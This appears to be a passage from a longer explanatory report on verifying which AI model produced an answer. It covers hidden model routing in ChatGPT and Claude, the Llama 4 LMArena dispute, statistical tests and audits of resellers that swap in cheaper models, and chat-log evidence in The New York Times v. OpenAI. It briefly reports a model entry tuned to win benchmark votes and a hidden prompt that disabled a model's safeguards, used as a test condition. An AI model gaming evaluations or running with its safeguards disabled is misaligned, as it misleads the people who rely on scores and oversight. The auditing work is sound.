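| Emotional content | GPT-4o to GPT-5, autumn 2025 | The model's name, if the user asks |
| Cyber flag in Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, February 2026 | At first only the log; later a notice too |
| Safety flag in Claude's apps | Fable 5.1 to an Opus model | A notice and a label on the answer |
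| Fault at the provider | GPT-5.3-Codex in Copilot | A status page entry |

### Should the company tell the user?

The best argument for not telling users about a switch is the one Anthropic gave for Fable 5, that abusers can probe a visible safeguard for weak points. During an outage, most customers would also rather get an answer from a similar model than an error, and few want a message about every server fault. In emotional conversations, a person in distress might take a notice as a rejection.

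The argument about abusers doesn't apply well to Codex. The log showed GPT-5.2 from the start, and anyone skilled enough to misuse GPT-5.3-Codex for hacking could read it. The people who didn't know about the switch were ordinary developers whose requests had been flagged by mistake. OpenAI relied on their reports to tune the classifier, but they couldn't report a switch they didn't know about.

Anthropic's conduct in June 2026 also weakens the argument that notices would warn abusers. Goldman reported that when Fable 5 launched, Anthropic openly redirected cybersecurity and biology requests and hid only the safeguard against frontier AI development. If warning abusers were a decisive objection to notices, it should have applied first to biology, where misuse could kill the most people. Anthropic has since found another way to discourage probing, by charging for it. According to Anthropic's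 *Refusals and fallback*, customers pay for refusals in three categories, including biology and frontier AI development, even when they receive no output. Honest customers refused by mistake pay too, though Anthropic chose the categories where it measures few false positives.

Customers paid for a named product. The careful model may have served GPT-4o subscribers better in some of those conversations, but they hadn't selected it. OpenAI could reasonably refuse to let GPT-4o handle a conversation about suicide and still show the replacement's name above the reply.

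Hidden switching also spoils research. Suppose a psychologist tests GPT-4o in ChatGPT with 300 messages, 100 of them about grief. GPT-4o would handle 60% of any group of messages well, and the replacement model 90%. If the router sends all 100 grief messages and no others to the replacement, the study will find that GPT-4o succeeds 70% of the time overall and does best on grief messages. Both findings would be wrong, and a colleague who repeated the test after OpenAI adjusted its classifier would get different results. If the answering model were recorded for each message, the psychologist could easily separate the two models' results.

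Evaluators now have to plan for a different model answering some requests. The UK's AI Security Institute lets users of its testing software name up to three fallback models for Claude Fable 5. If they name none, the software records a refusal, so a score combines answers from different models only if users have chosen to allow it.

The two sides want compatible things, because a company can name the model that answered without explaining what triggered the classifier.

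### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose in late 2026

Anthropic discloses more about model switches. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that when Anthropic made Fable 5's hidden safeguard visible in June, it also promised API customers a reason for each refusal. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, its apps now show a notice when a switch happens and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Biology requests go to Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. The model menu then stays on Opus. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged message pauses the conversation. Anthropic promises the same notice and label for Opus 5 in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

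The API switches models only if the customer asks for it. Each answer then includes a field naming the model that wrote it, a marker where one model took over from another, and a list of every attempt. Overload doesn't trigger a switch, so the customer gets the error.

A carelessly written program can still record the wrong model. If a classifier stops Fable 5 partway through a streamed answer, the opening message has already named Fable 5, and only the marker and the final list show that Opus finished it. After a fallback, Anthropic also stores for about an hour which model took over, and may send later turns straight to that model. Those turns carry no marker because no model refused, so a program that only counts markers will miss them.

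OpenAI discloses less about switching in ChatGPT. In October 2026 its help page still included the sentence "ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety", without naming the model that would answer or explaining how a user would know. The late-November version omits the sentence. OpenAI may have stopped the switching or only edited the page.

In *Three possible bugs*, from mid-2026, a subscriber reported that requests sent with Pro selected seemed to go to GPT-5.5 mini, but said the problem might affect only one account. If each answer had been labeled with the model that produced it, the subscriber could have checked whether this was happening.

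### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

Meta's dispute in April 2025 resembles this one, except that nobody intercepted users' requests. The website LMArena ranks models by having people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Meta entered a version of its new Llama 4 Maverick, which took second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta then released Maverick's weights for anyone to download, and users noticed that the released model lacked the ranked version's chatty, emoji-filled style.

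Meta had labelled its entry "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, despite its headline, that the label was correct and that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models. But Meta did not make clear that the ranking didn't apply to the model people could download.

LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. The Decoder (2025) reports that they included the users' prompts, both models' answers and the votes, and that the experimental model's answers were consistently longer, with heavier formatting and more emoticons. Readers could judge whether voters had rewarded substance or style. In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted, LMArena said Meta should have disclosed that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference", and promised to change its policies and add the public version.

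The second test was more decisive. The public version of Meta's model ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AINews reported. Anyone with the hardware could also run the released weights on the published prompts and compare the answers, which GPT-4o's subscribers could never do. These comparisons still don't show whether Meta tuned its entry by retraining it or with a system prompt, since either could produce the same text.

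A related problem can arise on LMArena, which lets companies test several unreleased variants. It marks a released model's score as preliminary until the model collects enough new votes. The new votes matter because part of the top score among ten variants will be due to luck.

### A signed receipt

The log that exposed the Codex switch was a few lines of text that anyone could have typed, but it was convincing because OpenAI admitted the practice. A signed receipt would remove the need for an admission. With each answer, the provider would return a short record, signed with its private key, containing hashes of the request and the answer, the time, the exact model version and, if the router had overridden the customer's choice, a general reason such as "safety" or "capacity".

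Suppose a GPT-4o subscriber kept receipts for 1,000 messages, and 40 of them named gpt-5-chat-safety. The subscriber could prove to a regulator that OpenAI's servers had reported another model 40 times, and OpenAI could not claim the receipts were forged. Subscribers could pool their receipts to estimate how common switching was, although people who save receipts are probably not typical users. The psychologist could publish the receipts with the study.

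Users would still have to trust the company about which model ran. A provider could sign an answer from a cheaper model as "GPT-4o", and the signature would be valid. But the false claim would be on record, so a leaked server log or a court order could later expose it. The stated reason for switching models would be no easier to check, because a company short of machines could write "safety" when the real reason was "capacity".

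A model name can also cover more than one configuration. Under the hidden safeguards that Anthropic first planned, a receipt for a weakened answer would still have truthfully named the model as "Fable 5". Adding a hash of the weights would commit the company to one particular file, but showing that this file produced the answer requires the methods described in "Proofs that a given model produced a given answer". Receipts would not have prevented the Llama 4 dispute, because the receipts for those LMArena answers would have carried the same accurate label that readers had already misunderstood.

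Signed receipts would work best against someone who doesn't hold the signing key. A reseller that advertises GPT-5 but answers with a cheaper model cannot produce OpenAI's signature for that answer. Without receipts, customers have to infer the model from its behaviour, as "Testing whether resellers and hosts serve the model they name" explains.

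## Testing whether resellers and hosts serve the model they name

Providers don't yet sign receipts for their answers, so a customer who buys "GPT-5" from a reseller has to judge from the text whether GPT-5 wrote it. Researchers have built statistical tests for this, and in 2026 they published results for 33 sellers. The tests catch crude swaps fairly well but are much weaker against subtle or occasional ones.

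### The market

The official way to reach a model is its developer's own API. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights, and hosts such as Amazon and Microsoft sell access to copies they run on their own machines. Gateways sell many companies' models through a single account, and some, such as OpenRouter, disclose which company handles each request. Unofficial resellers, or "shadow APIs", also offer GPT-5 or Gemini but don't disclose where they send requests.

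People use unofficial resellers because they are cheaper, easier to pay, or available where the official service is not. OpenAI, for example, doesn't sell its API in China, Russia or Iran. *Real Money, Fake Models* found 17 such resellers used for experiments in 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals who don't properly identify themselves run 15 of the 17, and four had shut down by the time the study came out. If a reseller swapped the model, a paper that reports results for GPT-5 may have tested a different model.

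A reseller that pays OpenAI's full price and charges its customers the same makes no profit, but it could make one by substituting a small open-weight model that costs a fraction as much to run. One reseller in the study charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, which has only nine billion weights. Another charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-4o mini, and its answers resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B.

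Hosts of open-weight models compete on price and speed, so they have a reason to quantize: storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 takes a quarter of the memory. A host can also distort a model innocently, for instance through a bug or by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) analysed a sample of API traffic from late 2025 and found that hosts of the same model differed in price, speed and the length of text they accept. It concluded that a model's name is not enough to tell customers what they are buying.

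### Model Equality Testing

With an open-weight model, a tester can run the genuine weights and compare the answers with the host's. Two copies of the same model can give different answers to the same question, so the tester must check whether the host's answers differ from the genuine ones by more than the genuine ones differ from each other. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) gives a procedure for this.

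1. Choose the prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
2. Collect answers of up to 50 tokens, with 10 per prompt from the host and 10 per prompt from the reference weights, using the same settings.
3. Measure how far apart the two sets are, using the formula below.
4. Find out how large that distance gets by chance. The tester draws both sets from the reference weights, computes the distance, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the host's distance is larger than 95% of these, the test flags the host.

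The distance is called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 · E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, q and q′ are two of the host's answers, and E is an average over all such pairs. The function k counts the positions where two answers have the same token. Suppose two reference answers match at 10 of the 50 positions on average, as do two of the host's answers, but a reference answer and a host's answer match at only 8. The distance is 10 + 10 − 2 × 8 = 4. If the host were running the same model, all three averages would be about 10 and the distance would be close to zero.

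In simulations with models the researchers had deliberately altered, the test detected a typical quantized or watermarked model 77.4% of the time with 10 answers per prompt. It detected 16-bit weights in place of 32-bit ones much less often. It always detected when one model was replaced by another, except within the Llama family, where it detected about three-quarters of swaps between similar models.

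Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (each a model as sold by one host) in the summer of 2024, covering four of Meta's Llama models at nine companies. The test cost less than $1 per endpoint and flagged 11 of them.

Some of the 11 may have been false alarms, because a test with a 5% error rate flags about one honest endpoint in 20. If all 31 had been honest and the tests were independent, the expected number of false alarms would have been about 1.6 (31 × 0.05), and the chance of at least one would have been about 80% (1 − 0.95³¹ ≈ 0.80). A single failure among 31 hosts is therefore almost no evidence of a swap, but 11 or more false alarms would happen only about once in six million attempts. A second round of tests would help to identify the honest endpoints that were wrongly flagged, because an honest endpoint has only a 1-in-400 chance of failing twice by luck.

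Failing the test does not show what the host did. Some hosts' answers were further from the genuine model's than a completely different model's would have been, which could mean a swap or badly wrong settings. The results are more than two years old, so they are weak evidence of how hosts behave now.

In the autumn of 2025, Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, published a comparison of hosts called the K2 Vendor Verifier. Users had complained that Kimi K2 was unreliable at calling tools, and Moonshot had noticed that the results varied a lot between hosts. The verifier sends the same requests to Moonshot's own API and to other hosts, then compares how often the model calls a tool and whether the calls follow the required format. Moonshot's advice to hosts included updating their serving software, which suggests that it blamed much of the trouble on faulty set-ups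 rather than on hosts swapping in cheaper models.

A comparison like this shows developers whether their software will work, which a statistical distance does not. Moonshot knows better than anyone how Kimi should behave, and poor hosting harms its reputation. But it competes with the hosts it grades and uses its own API as the standard, so it helps that outsiders can run the same kind of comparison.

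### The rank-based test

Model Equality Testing sends each prompt to the host several times. A dishonest host could notice the repetition and use the genuine model only for those requests. Zhu, Ye and colleagues designed a test that needs only one answer per prompt and works with ordinary questions. Their 2025 paper, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, was presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

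The tester sends each question once to the host and many times to a local copy of the genuine model, then scores every answer. At each position in an answer, the genuine model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens the answer used, so an answer with many unlikely tokens scores high.

The tester then calculates the fraction of local answers that score lower than the host's answer. If 37 of 100 local answers do, the host's answer has a rank of 0.37. If the host runs the genuine model, its answer comes from the same distribution as the local ones, so its rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Over 100 questions, about 10 ranks should fall in each tenth of that range. A substitute model tends to choose tokens that the genuine model considers unlikely, which pushes the ranks towards 1.

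A standard statistic, the Cramér–von Mises, measures how uneven the ranks are:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

Here n is the number of questions, and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest rank. The term (2i − 1)/(2n) is the value that rank would have if the ranks were evenly spaced. With four questions, the evenly spaced ranks are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, and ω² ≈ 0.02. If the host's ranks are 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, ω² is about 0.61. The tester flags the host if a value this large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

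With the same number of requests, this test was better than Model Equality Testing at detecting quantized weights, further training, a hidden prompt that disabled the model's safeguards, and replacement by another model. On five models sold by real hosts, its results mostly agreed with those of the older tests. It requires a machine that can run the genuine model, and that machine and the host have to use the same sampling settings.

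### API-TAIL and the problem of honest variety

Hosts choose different default temperatures, add repetition penalties and insert system prompts, usually without documenting any of this. A test that compares a host with a single reference set-up may therefore flag an honest host. *API-TAIL*, which TokenRhythm Technologies released in October 2026, is designed to ignore these differences in settings and still catch a host that sends only some requests to a cheaper model.

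It relies on the fact that a changed setting shifts all of a host's answers in the same direction, while an occasional substitute produces a few answers that stand out from the rest. The auditor collects one answer to each of 200 prompts and scores every answer with

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

where sₜ measures how surprising the token at position t is to the claimed model, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the average and variance of that surprise when the claimed model itself is writing. A genuine answer should score near zero and should rarely score above 3.

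The auditor next looks for the temperature at which the 200 scores are centred on zero, which removes any shift that affects all of them, and then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a limit for that count, the auditor generates answers from the genuine model under 16 to 19 set-ups that an honest host might plausibly use, works out a threshold for each, and takes the highest. Sending the requests costs less than 16 cents, and the scoring takes two to eight minutes on one graphics chip.

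TokenRhythm tried this on 26 endpoints it judged honest, which served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. TokenRhythm then simulated dishonest hosts by mixing in real answers from cheaper or older models. The table gives the share of simulated audits with ordinary user settings and 200 requests that caught a host claiming to serve Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute model | 5% of requests swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
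|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows are for the same older model, served by different companies. Whether the test catches a substitute at all can therefore depend on how a company serves it. Even with the requests doubled to 400, the test caught none of the 10% swaps in the last row.

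TokenRhythm also ran the two older tests with thresholds loose enough to accept the same range of honest set-ups. Neither caught any of the 10% swaps tested. TokenRhythm adapted both tests itself and had an interest in the result, but a separate check with 10 answers per prompt, as Gao and colleagues had used, also caught nothing. A test that has to accept more kinds of honest behaviour will also let more dishonest behaviour pass.

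An auditor also has to decide what counts as honest. TokenRhythm treated 8-bit weights as acceptable and put hosts with 4-bit weights in a separate group. A customer might set a different threshold, especially if the host never mentioned quantization. Testing cannot determine this threshold, which is the allowance ε in Zhou and colleagues' definition.

Other tests try to estimate the share of requests a seller diverts to a different model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) does this across 16 models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also calculates in advance how many requests an audit will need. That test can estimate the diverted share only if the substitute is in its set of known models.

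### Unofficial resellers

Nobody outside OpenAI can run GPT-5, so audits of resellers use the official API as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* used this method between September and December 2025. It covered three of the 17 resellers, chosen for their popularity and range of models, and tested eight models at each, for a total of 24 endpoints. Its main tool was LLMmap, a fingerprinting program that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are closest.

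Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed the fingerprint test, LLMmap. Another three matched the right model but at a suspiciously large distance. The researchers checked their tools on six endpoints they set up themselves, three that served the model they named and three that served a different one. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the tests on unswapped models and missed 5% of the swaps, while Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. At a 3% rate, 24 endpoints serving the right models would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance doesn't explain the 11 failures. But the trial didn't cover everything a real reseller might do, and Wang and colleagues showed that a system prompt added by the provider can make an unchanged model look like a swapped one.

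For GPT-5, the fingerprint is good evidence that the service at two of the resellers differed from OpenAI's, but weak evidence that they were serving GLM-4-9B, the closest match. Their endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a set of hard competition math problems. Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size as GLM-4-9B, solved only 3% of them, so GLM-4-9B probably didn't write those answers. The match was also poor, with a distance of 20.9 at one reseller and 23.5 at the other, compared with 13.1 between the official GPT-5 and its own reference. The resellers might have served some other model, or GPT-5 with altered instructions, that resembled GLM-4 more than anything else on LLMmap's list.

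Gemini 2.5 Flash's fingerprint matched at all three resellers, so a check of the model's identity alone would have found nothing wrong. But on questions from a medical licensing exam, the model got about 37% right through the resellers, compared with 83.82% through Google's API. The researchers suspect that the resellers used the real model and turned off or cut its reasoning to save money. All three resellers did almost equally badly, so they may also have been buying from the same supplier.

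### Gateways

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) audited 10 commercial gateways in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, a paper for the 2026 Internet Measurement Conference. They compiled 55 test questions on mathematics, science, geography and recent events, some from existing tests, and collected answers from 24 models through the official APIs. They trained a classifier for each model to recognise its answers from features such as correctness, the number of reasoning steps and formatting. They sent every question to each gateway five times, giving 275 answers per model.

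The classifiers recognised 97% of the official GPT-5's answers. Of the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, five scored between 89% and 97%, and the other four scored 71%, 48%, 35% and 13%. If the classifier recognised 97% of genuine answers and never mistook another model for GPT-5, a score of 48% would mean that about half the answers came from another model. But a hidden system prompt that changed the style of every answer could also lower the score, so the percentages can't be read as the share of answers that came from another model.

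The gateway that scored 35% for GPT-5 scored 90% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a good score for one model doesn't show that a seller's other models would score well. Lin and colleagues also held 25-turn conversations in which they told GPT-4o a preference, changed it halfway through and asked about it at the end. GPT-4o passed the final check in all five conversations through the official API, but in only two of five through one gateway. The gateway may have been dropping the early part of the conversation to save tokens, or using a weaker model.

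Eight of the gateways charged what their published prices and reported token counts implied. One charged 7.6% more than that, and another 62.8% more.

### Relays selling GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5

Wu, Zhao and colleagues published the most recent audit, *What the Middleman Delivers*, in November 2026. They tested 20 relays, their word for services that forward requests to other companies' models. Ten charged less than the official price and ten charged the same or more. An individual in the United States could sign up for all of them in English and pay by card or PayPal, so the sample leaves out much of the market that *Real Money, Fake Models* examined.

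The test used questions that the official model answered correctly and that at least two of three cheaper models got wrong. There were 25 questions for each model, each asked five times. At one cheap relay, the model sold as "Claude Opus 5" got 41% right, while the official API got 100% on the same questions. The gap was about as large in a repeat test.

The test flagged seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the other ten, each for at least one model. If price made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, which falls short of the usual 5% standard. When Wu and colleagues used a stricter definition of a flagged relay, the figure dropped to 2%. They caution against treating this as stronger evidence because they added the analysis after the main one had missed the standard. *Real Money, Fake Models* found no link between a reseller's price and its loss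 of accuracy, though with only 24 endpoints it could easily have missed one. A low price is a reason for suspicion, but paying more gives little assurance of getting the named model.

Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 of the original 36 combinations of relay and model. Seven of the 35 gained or lost a flag, though six relays failed both times. Some relays may have changed suppliers between tests, and some of the flag changes may have been noise. The researchers didn't run a full repeat of the official API against itself, which would have shown how often flags change by chance alone.

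An unflagged relay could still be swapping models. Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that sold GPT-6 Astra but answered some requests with GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same family. Their test caught the relay 4% of the time when it swapped a quarter of the requests, and 78% of the time when it swapped half. When the relay used Claude Haiku 4.5 for a quarter of the requests, the test caught it every time. A dishonest relay would therefore be less likely to be caught if it used a substitute from the same family.

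They also found problems unrelated to which model was running. Four relays returned tool calls although the requests had forbidden them. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. At one of these five, the researchers could compare their account balance before and after, and the relay had charged them for the extra tokens. It may have added a long hidden prompt to each request or inflated the count. Its invoice matched its listed prices, so a customer who checked only the arithmetic would have found no error.

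### The limits of testing from outside

Cai and colleagues examined what tests can prove when a provider is trying not to get caught. Their classifiers failed to recognise quantized copies, and Model Equality Testing did not catch a provider that sent 20% of requests to a substitute model.

Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to each token it wrote. These carry much more information than the text alone, and they change when the weights change. But they also change with the rounding differences that make identical requests produce different outputs. A customer who sees a small discrepancy can't tell whether the host has quantized the model or just moved it to another machine. Cai and colleagues concluded that such checks don't work in practice because of this noise.

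*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a test that requests a single token many times and averages the log probabilities. Averaging reduces random noise, so small lasting changes become visible, and the test is cheap enough to run regularly. It can show that a service has changed since last week, but not whether last week's model was the one the service named. A harmless move to new hardware might also register as a change.

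Rare substitution is hard to catch without sending many requests. If a host swaps one request in 100, an auditor who sends 200 requests has a 13% chance of receiving no substituted answers (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13), and will otherwise usually receive only a few. A host could also swap only at busy times or only in long conversations, which a batch of short test questions could miss.

Closed models are harder still to test because they have no public weights to serve as a reference. A tester can compare a reseller with the official API, as the 2026 audits did, but then has to assume that the official API is serving the right model. The method therefore can't settle accusations against OpenAI or Anthropic themselves, though it can show that their service has changed over time. It also requires an official account, which many customers of unofficial resellers can't get, including researchers in countries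 where OpenAI doesn't sell its API, who have the most reason to run the test.

A seller that knows how fingerprinting works can also train a cheap model to imitate the fingerprint of an expensive one.

Cai and colleagues call software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" and favour servers whose hardware attests to what they are running (see "Signed model files and servers that prove what they run"). Both attestation and mathematical proofs of the computation (see "Proofs that a given model produced a given answer") need the provider's cooperation. Their criticism of software-only methods is fair when a seller quantizes the weights, swaps the model for only a small share of requests, or works to hide the swap. It is too harsh for the careless sellers that the audits kept finding. If a seller's "Claude Opus 5" misses 59% of the questions the official one gets right, a customer with an official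 account can find that out with a few hundred requests and has reason to be suspicious, without any special hardware.

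## Chat logs as evidence in The New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times filed a copyright case against OpenAI on December 27, 2023. Both sides agree that OpenAI's models wrote the disputed text, so the case doesn't require identifying which model wrote an answer, as audits of resellers do. They disagree about how often ChatGPT gives users the newspaper's articles word for word, and OpenAI holds nearly all the evidence in its stored conversations.

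### The exhibit and the reply

The Times submitted Exhibit J with its complaint, a set of examples in which GPT-4 reproduced long passages of its articles. OpenAI replied in January 2024 that such copying, which it calls regurgitation, was "a rare bug" and that the Times had manipulated its prompts, often by pasting in long excerpts. It did not accuse the newspaper of inventing the examples. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* still includes the charge of manipulation.

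If a tester types the first three paragraphs of an article and the model supplies the fourth, the model must have stored the article in some form, which supports a claim about training. But the test is weak evidence that people use ChatGPT to get around the paywall, because the tester already had the first three paragraphs. To find out what ordinary readers get from ChatGPT, someone has to look at their chat logs.

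Exhibit J is also hard to trace. In March 2026 OpenAI asked the court to make the Times hand over the prompts and outputs behind it, and to let OpenAI question the consultant who worked on it, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reported. In a motion of July 9, 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026), the court's name for the Times and the other news organisations suing OpenAI, said OpenAI had searched its API logs for the Exhibit J examples soon after the suit began. The public version blacks out the result. They also allege that OpenAI has since destroyed virtually all of its API logs. If so, the Times may hold the best surviving record of how the model came to write the passages in Exhibit J.

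### The order to stop deleting

According to the plaintiffs, OpenAI keeps recent ChatGPT conversations in searchable tables for 30 days. It then deletes some, such as those users have asked it to delete, and compresses the rest for long-term storage. In January 2024, The Times asked OpenAI to preserve what its models had written. A year later the plaintiffs asked for a court order, and OpenAI answered that it lacked the technology to save only the conversations that mention their work.

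Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles the disputes over evidence. At a hearing on January 22, 2025, she worried that a user who had found a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT might hear about the lawsuit and ask OpenAI to delete everything. "I mean, isn't that directly the problem?" she asked. Any sample of the surviving chats would leave that user out.

On May 13, 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". OpenAI objected that nobody had shown the deleted chats to be relevant, that it was already keeping tens of billions of others, and that its users had a right to privacy. Wang rejected these objections in her *Order* (2025) of May 16. She said OpenAI was assuming that the deleted chats resembled the ones it kept, which nobody had tested, and she invited both sides to propose a test.

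The order affected millions of people who had nothing to do with the case. The Decoder reported that some companies saw it as a possible breach of OpenAI's contracts with them. OpenAI (2025) took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein, on June 3. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the request inappropriate. The duty lasted a little over four months. On October 9, Wang lifted it, effective September 26, but OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside and any chats from accounts the plaintiffs had flagged.

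The parties dispute whether OpenAI obeyed the order in the meantime. In May 2025 OpenAI told Wang that it was "taking the steps it can to comply". The plaintiffs say it took none. They rely on sworn testimony that Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee, gave on the company's behalf, though they had to black out most of it. In February 2026 Wang referred to "an ongoing issue about how and whether" OpenAI had complied. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies breaking the order.

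### Twenty million conversations

The parties then disputed how many chats the plaintiffs' experts could read. OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion. The plaintiffs later asked for 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, which the plaintiffs accepted as a first step. That sample was less than 0.05% of what OpenAI had stored, according to Tobitt (2025) in *OpenAI ordered to share 20 million ChatGPT user logs with news publishers*.

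OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample, wanting instead to search the chats itself and produce only the relevant ones. In early November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, saying it knew of no court that had ordered the "wholesale production of personal information at this scale" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025)). It argued that 99.99% of the chats were irrelevant to the case. OpenAI (2025), in its appeal to Stein on November 24, cited the legal scholar Paul Ohm's work on how anonymisation fails. This objection is serious, because a chat with the name removed can still mention a rare illness, a small town and an employer, and a neighbour could identify the user from those details. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext".

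Wang refused to reconsider in early December. She noted that OpenAI had gone to the expense of de-identifying all 20 million chats. She reasoned that the company had either planned to hand them over and changed its mind, or had never planned to and had done the work as a tactic or for some unknown reason. She wrote that neither possibility reflected well on OpenAI.

On January 5, 2026, Stein upheld her ruling. He found the privacy interest weaker than in a wiretap case OpenAI had cited, because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which keeps them in the ordinary course of business. He also said that OpenAI had found no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome way of getting evidence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that the judges rejected the search-first proposal.

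I think the reasoning about voluntary disclosure is the weakest part, because people who confide in a chatbot have not chosen to share their conversations with a newspaper's lawyers. The refusal to let OpenAI do the searching is easier to defend, because the accused company would have chosen the search terms and nobody else could have seen what those terms missed.

OpenAI had already delivered the sample on December 15, after an AI tool made 19 billion redactions, more than a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on January 22, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The plaintiffs say it still hides some of their own names and web addresses, which their experts were searching for.

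On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to block regurgitation (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). That number matches the combined size of two collections, of 78 million and 10 million chats, that the plaintiffs say OpenAI built for Project Giraffe, its internal work on regurgitation. They say the larger collection had already been stripped of personal details by June 2023. But in August 2025, Monaco swore that 20 million records was far more than he had ever put through the company's de-identification software, and that processing them would take three to four weeks.

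The July motion centres on these collections. In it, the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of hiding for two years that it could search its own logs. They want Wang to bar the company from using the 20 million sample and to treat it as established that ChatGPT copies their work on a substantial scale. OpenAI says the larger collection had been open to inspection since April 2025. In its August reply, it accused the plaintiffs of trying to "rewrite history" and to find an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It also accuses the Times of deleting evidence of the newspaper's own use of OpenAI's models.

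### What 24 matches can support

In September both sides asked Stein to decide the case without a trial. According to OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its expert found 24 cases of verbatim regurgitation in the 20 million chats, or 0.00012%, and the plaintiffs' experts got similar or lower rates. The two longest passages anyone identified were 29 and 43 words, much shorter than the passages in Exhibit J.

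Deliberate attempts to force copying produced slightly more of it. OpenAI's expert aimed more than 9,400 such prompts at 19 articles and extracted an average of 2.3% of their text. OpenAI says the plaintiffs' experts used over 250 million prompts and got partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the works they tried. So OpenAI is probably right that regurgitation is rare and hard to provoke. But three of the plaintiffs together own millions of articles, and 2% of those would be more than 100,000.

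The low rate also looks different at full scale. If 20 million chats are less than 0.05% of the total, the total is above 40 billion, and a rate of 24 in 20 million would mean some 48,000 verbatim copies. (That assumes the sample is typical of everything stored, including chats from after the filter.)

The sample may not be typical. OpenAI replaced more than a million of the chats originally selected because it had since deleted them, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The plaintiffs put the replacements at 10% of the sample, though these two figures come to a little under 9%. Even if the million deleted chats had contained regurgitation at ten times the normal rate, restoring them would have raised the count from 24 to about 35, which is still tiny.

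The plaintiffs have two better arguments. Billions of chats were gone before anyone drew the sample, because users had deleted them or turned off saving, and Wang's hypothetical reader would be among those users. The plaintiffs also say the replacements left too few chats in which ChatGPT had fetched a web page to answer a question. A count of verbatim copies also misses close paraphrases, and the 24 don't show how common those are.

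Because of the sanctions motion, the plaintiffs have not yet asked Stein to rule against OpenAI on ChatGPT's outputs, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. He had not decided the rest as of November 2, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

### What a log entry has to hold

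An investigator needs more than the text of a passage to trace it to the system that produced it. Each part of the log entry contains information that the other parts don't.

| The log entry holds | The question it answers |
|---|---|
| Time | Did the answer come before or after a new model, prompt or filter? |
| Account, or a random code standing for it | Did one tester get 300 passages, or did 300 readers get one each? |
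| Model version that actually answered | Did a router send the request elsewhere? |
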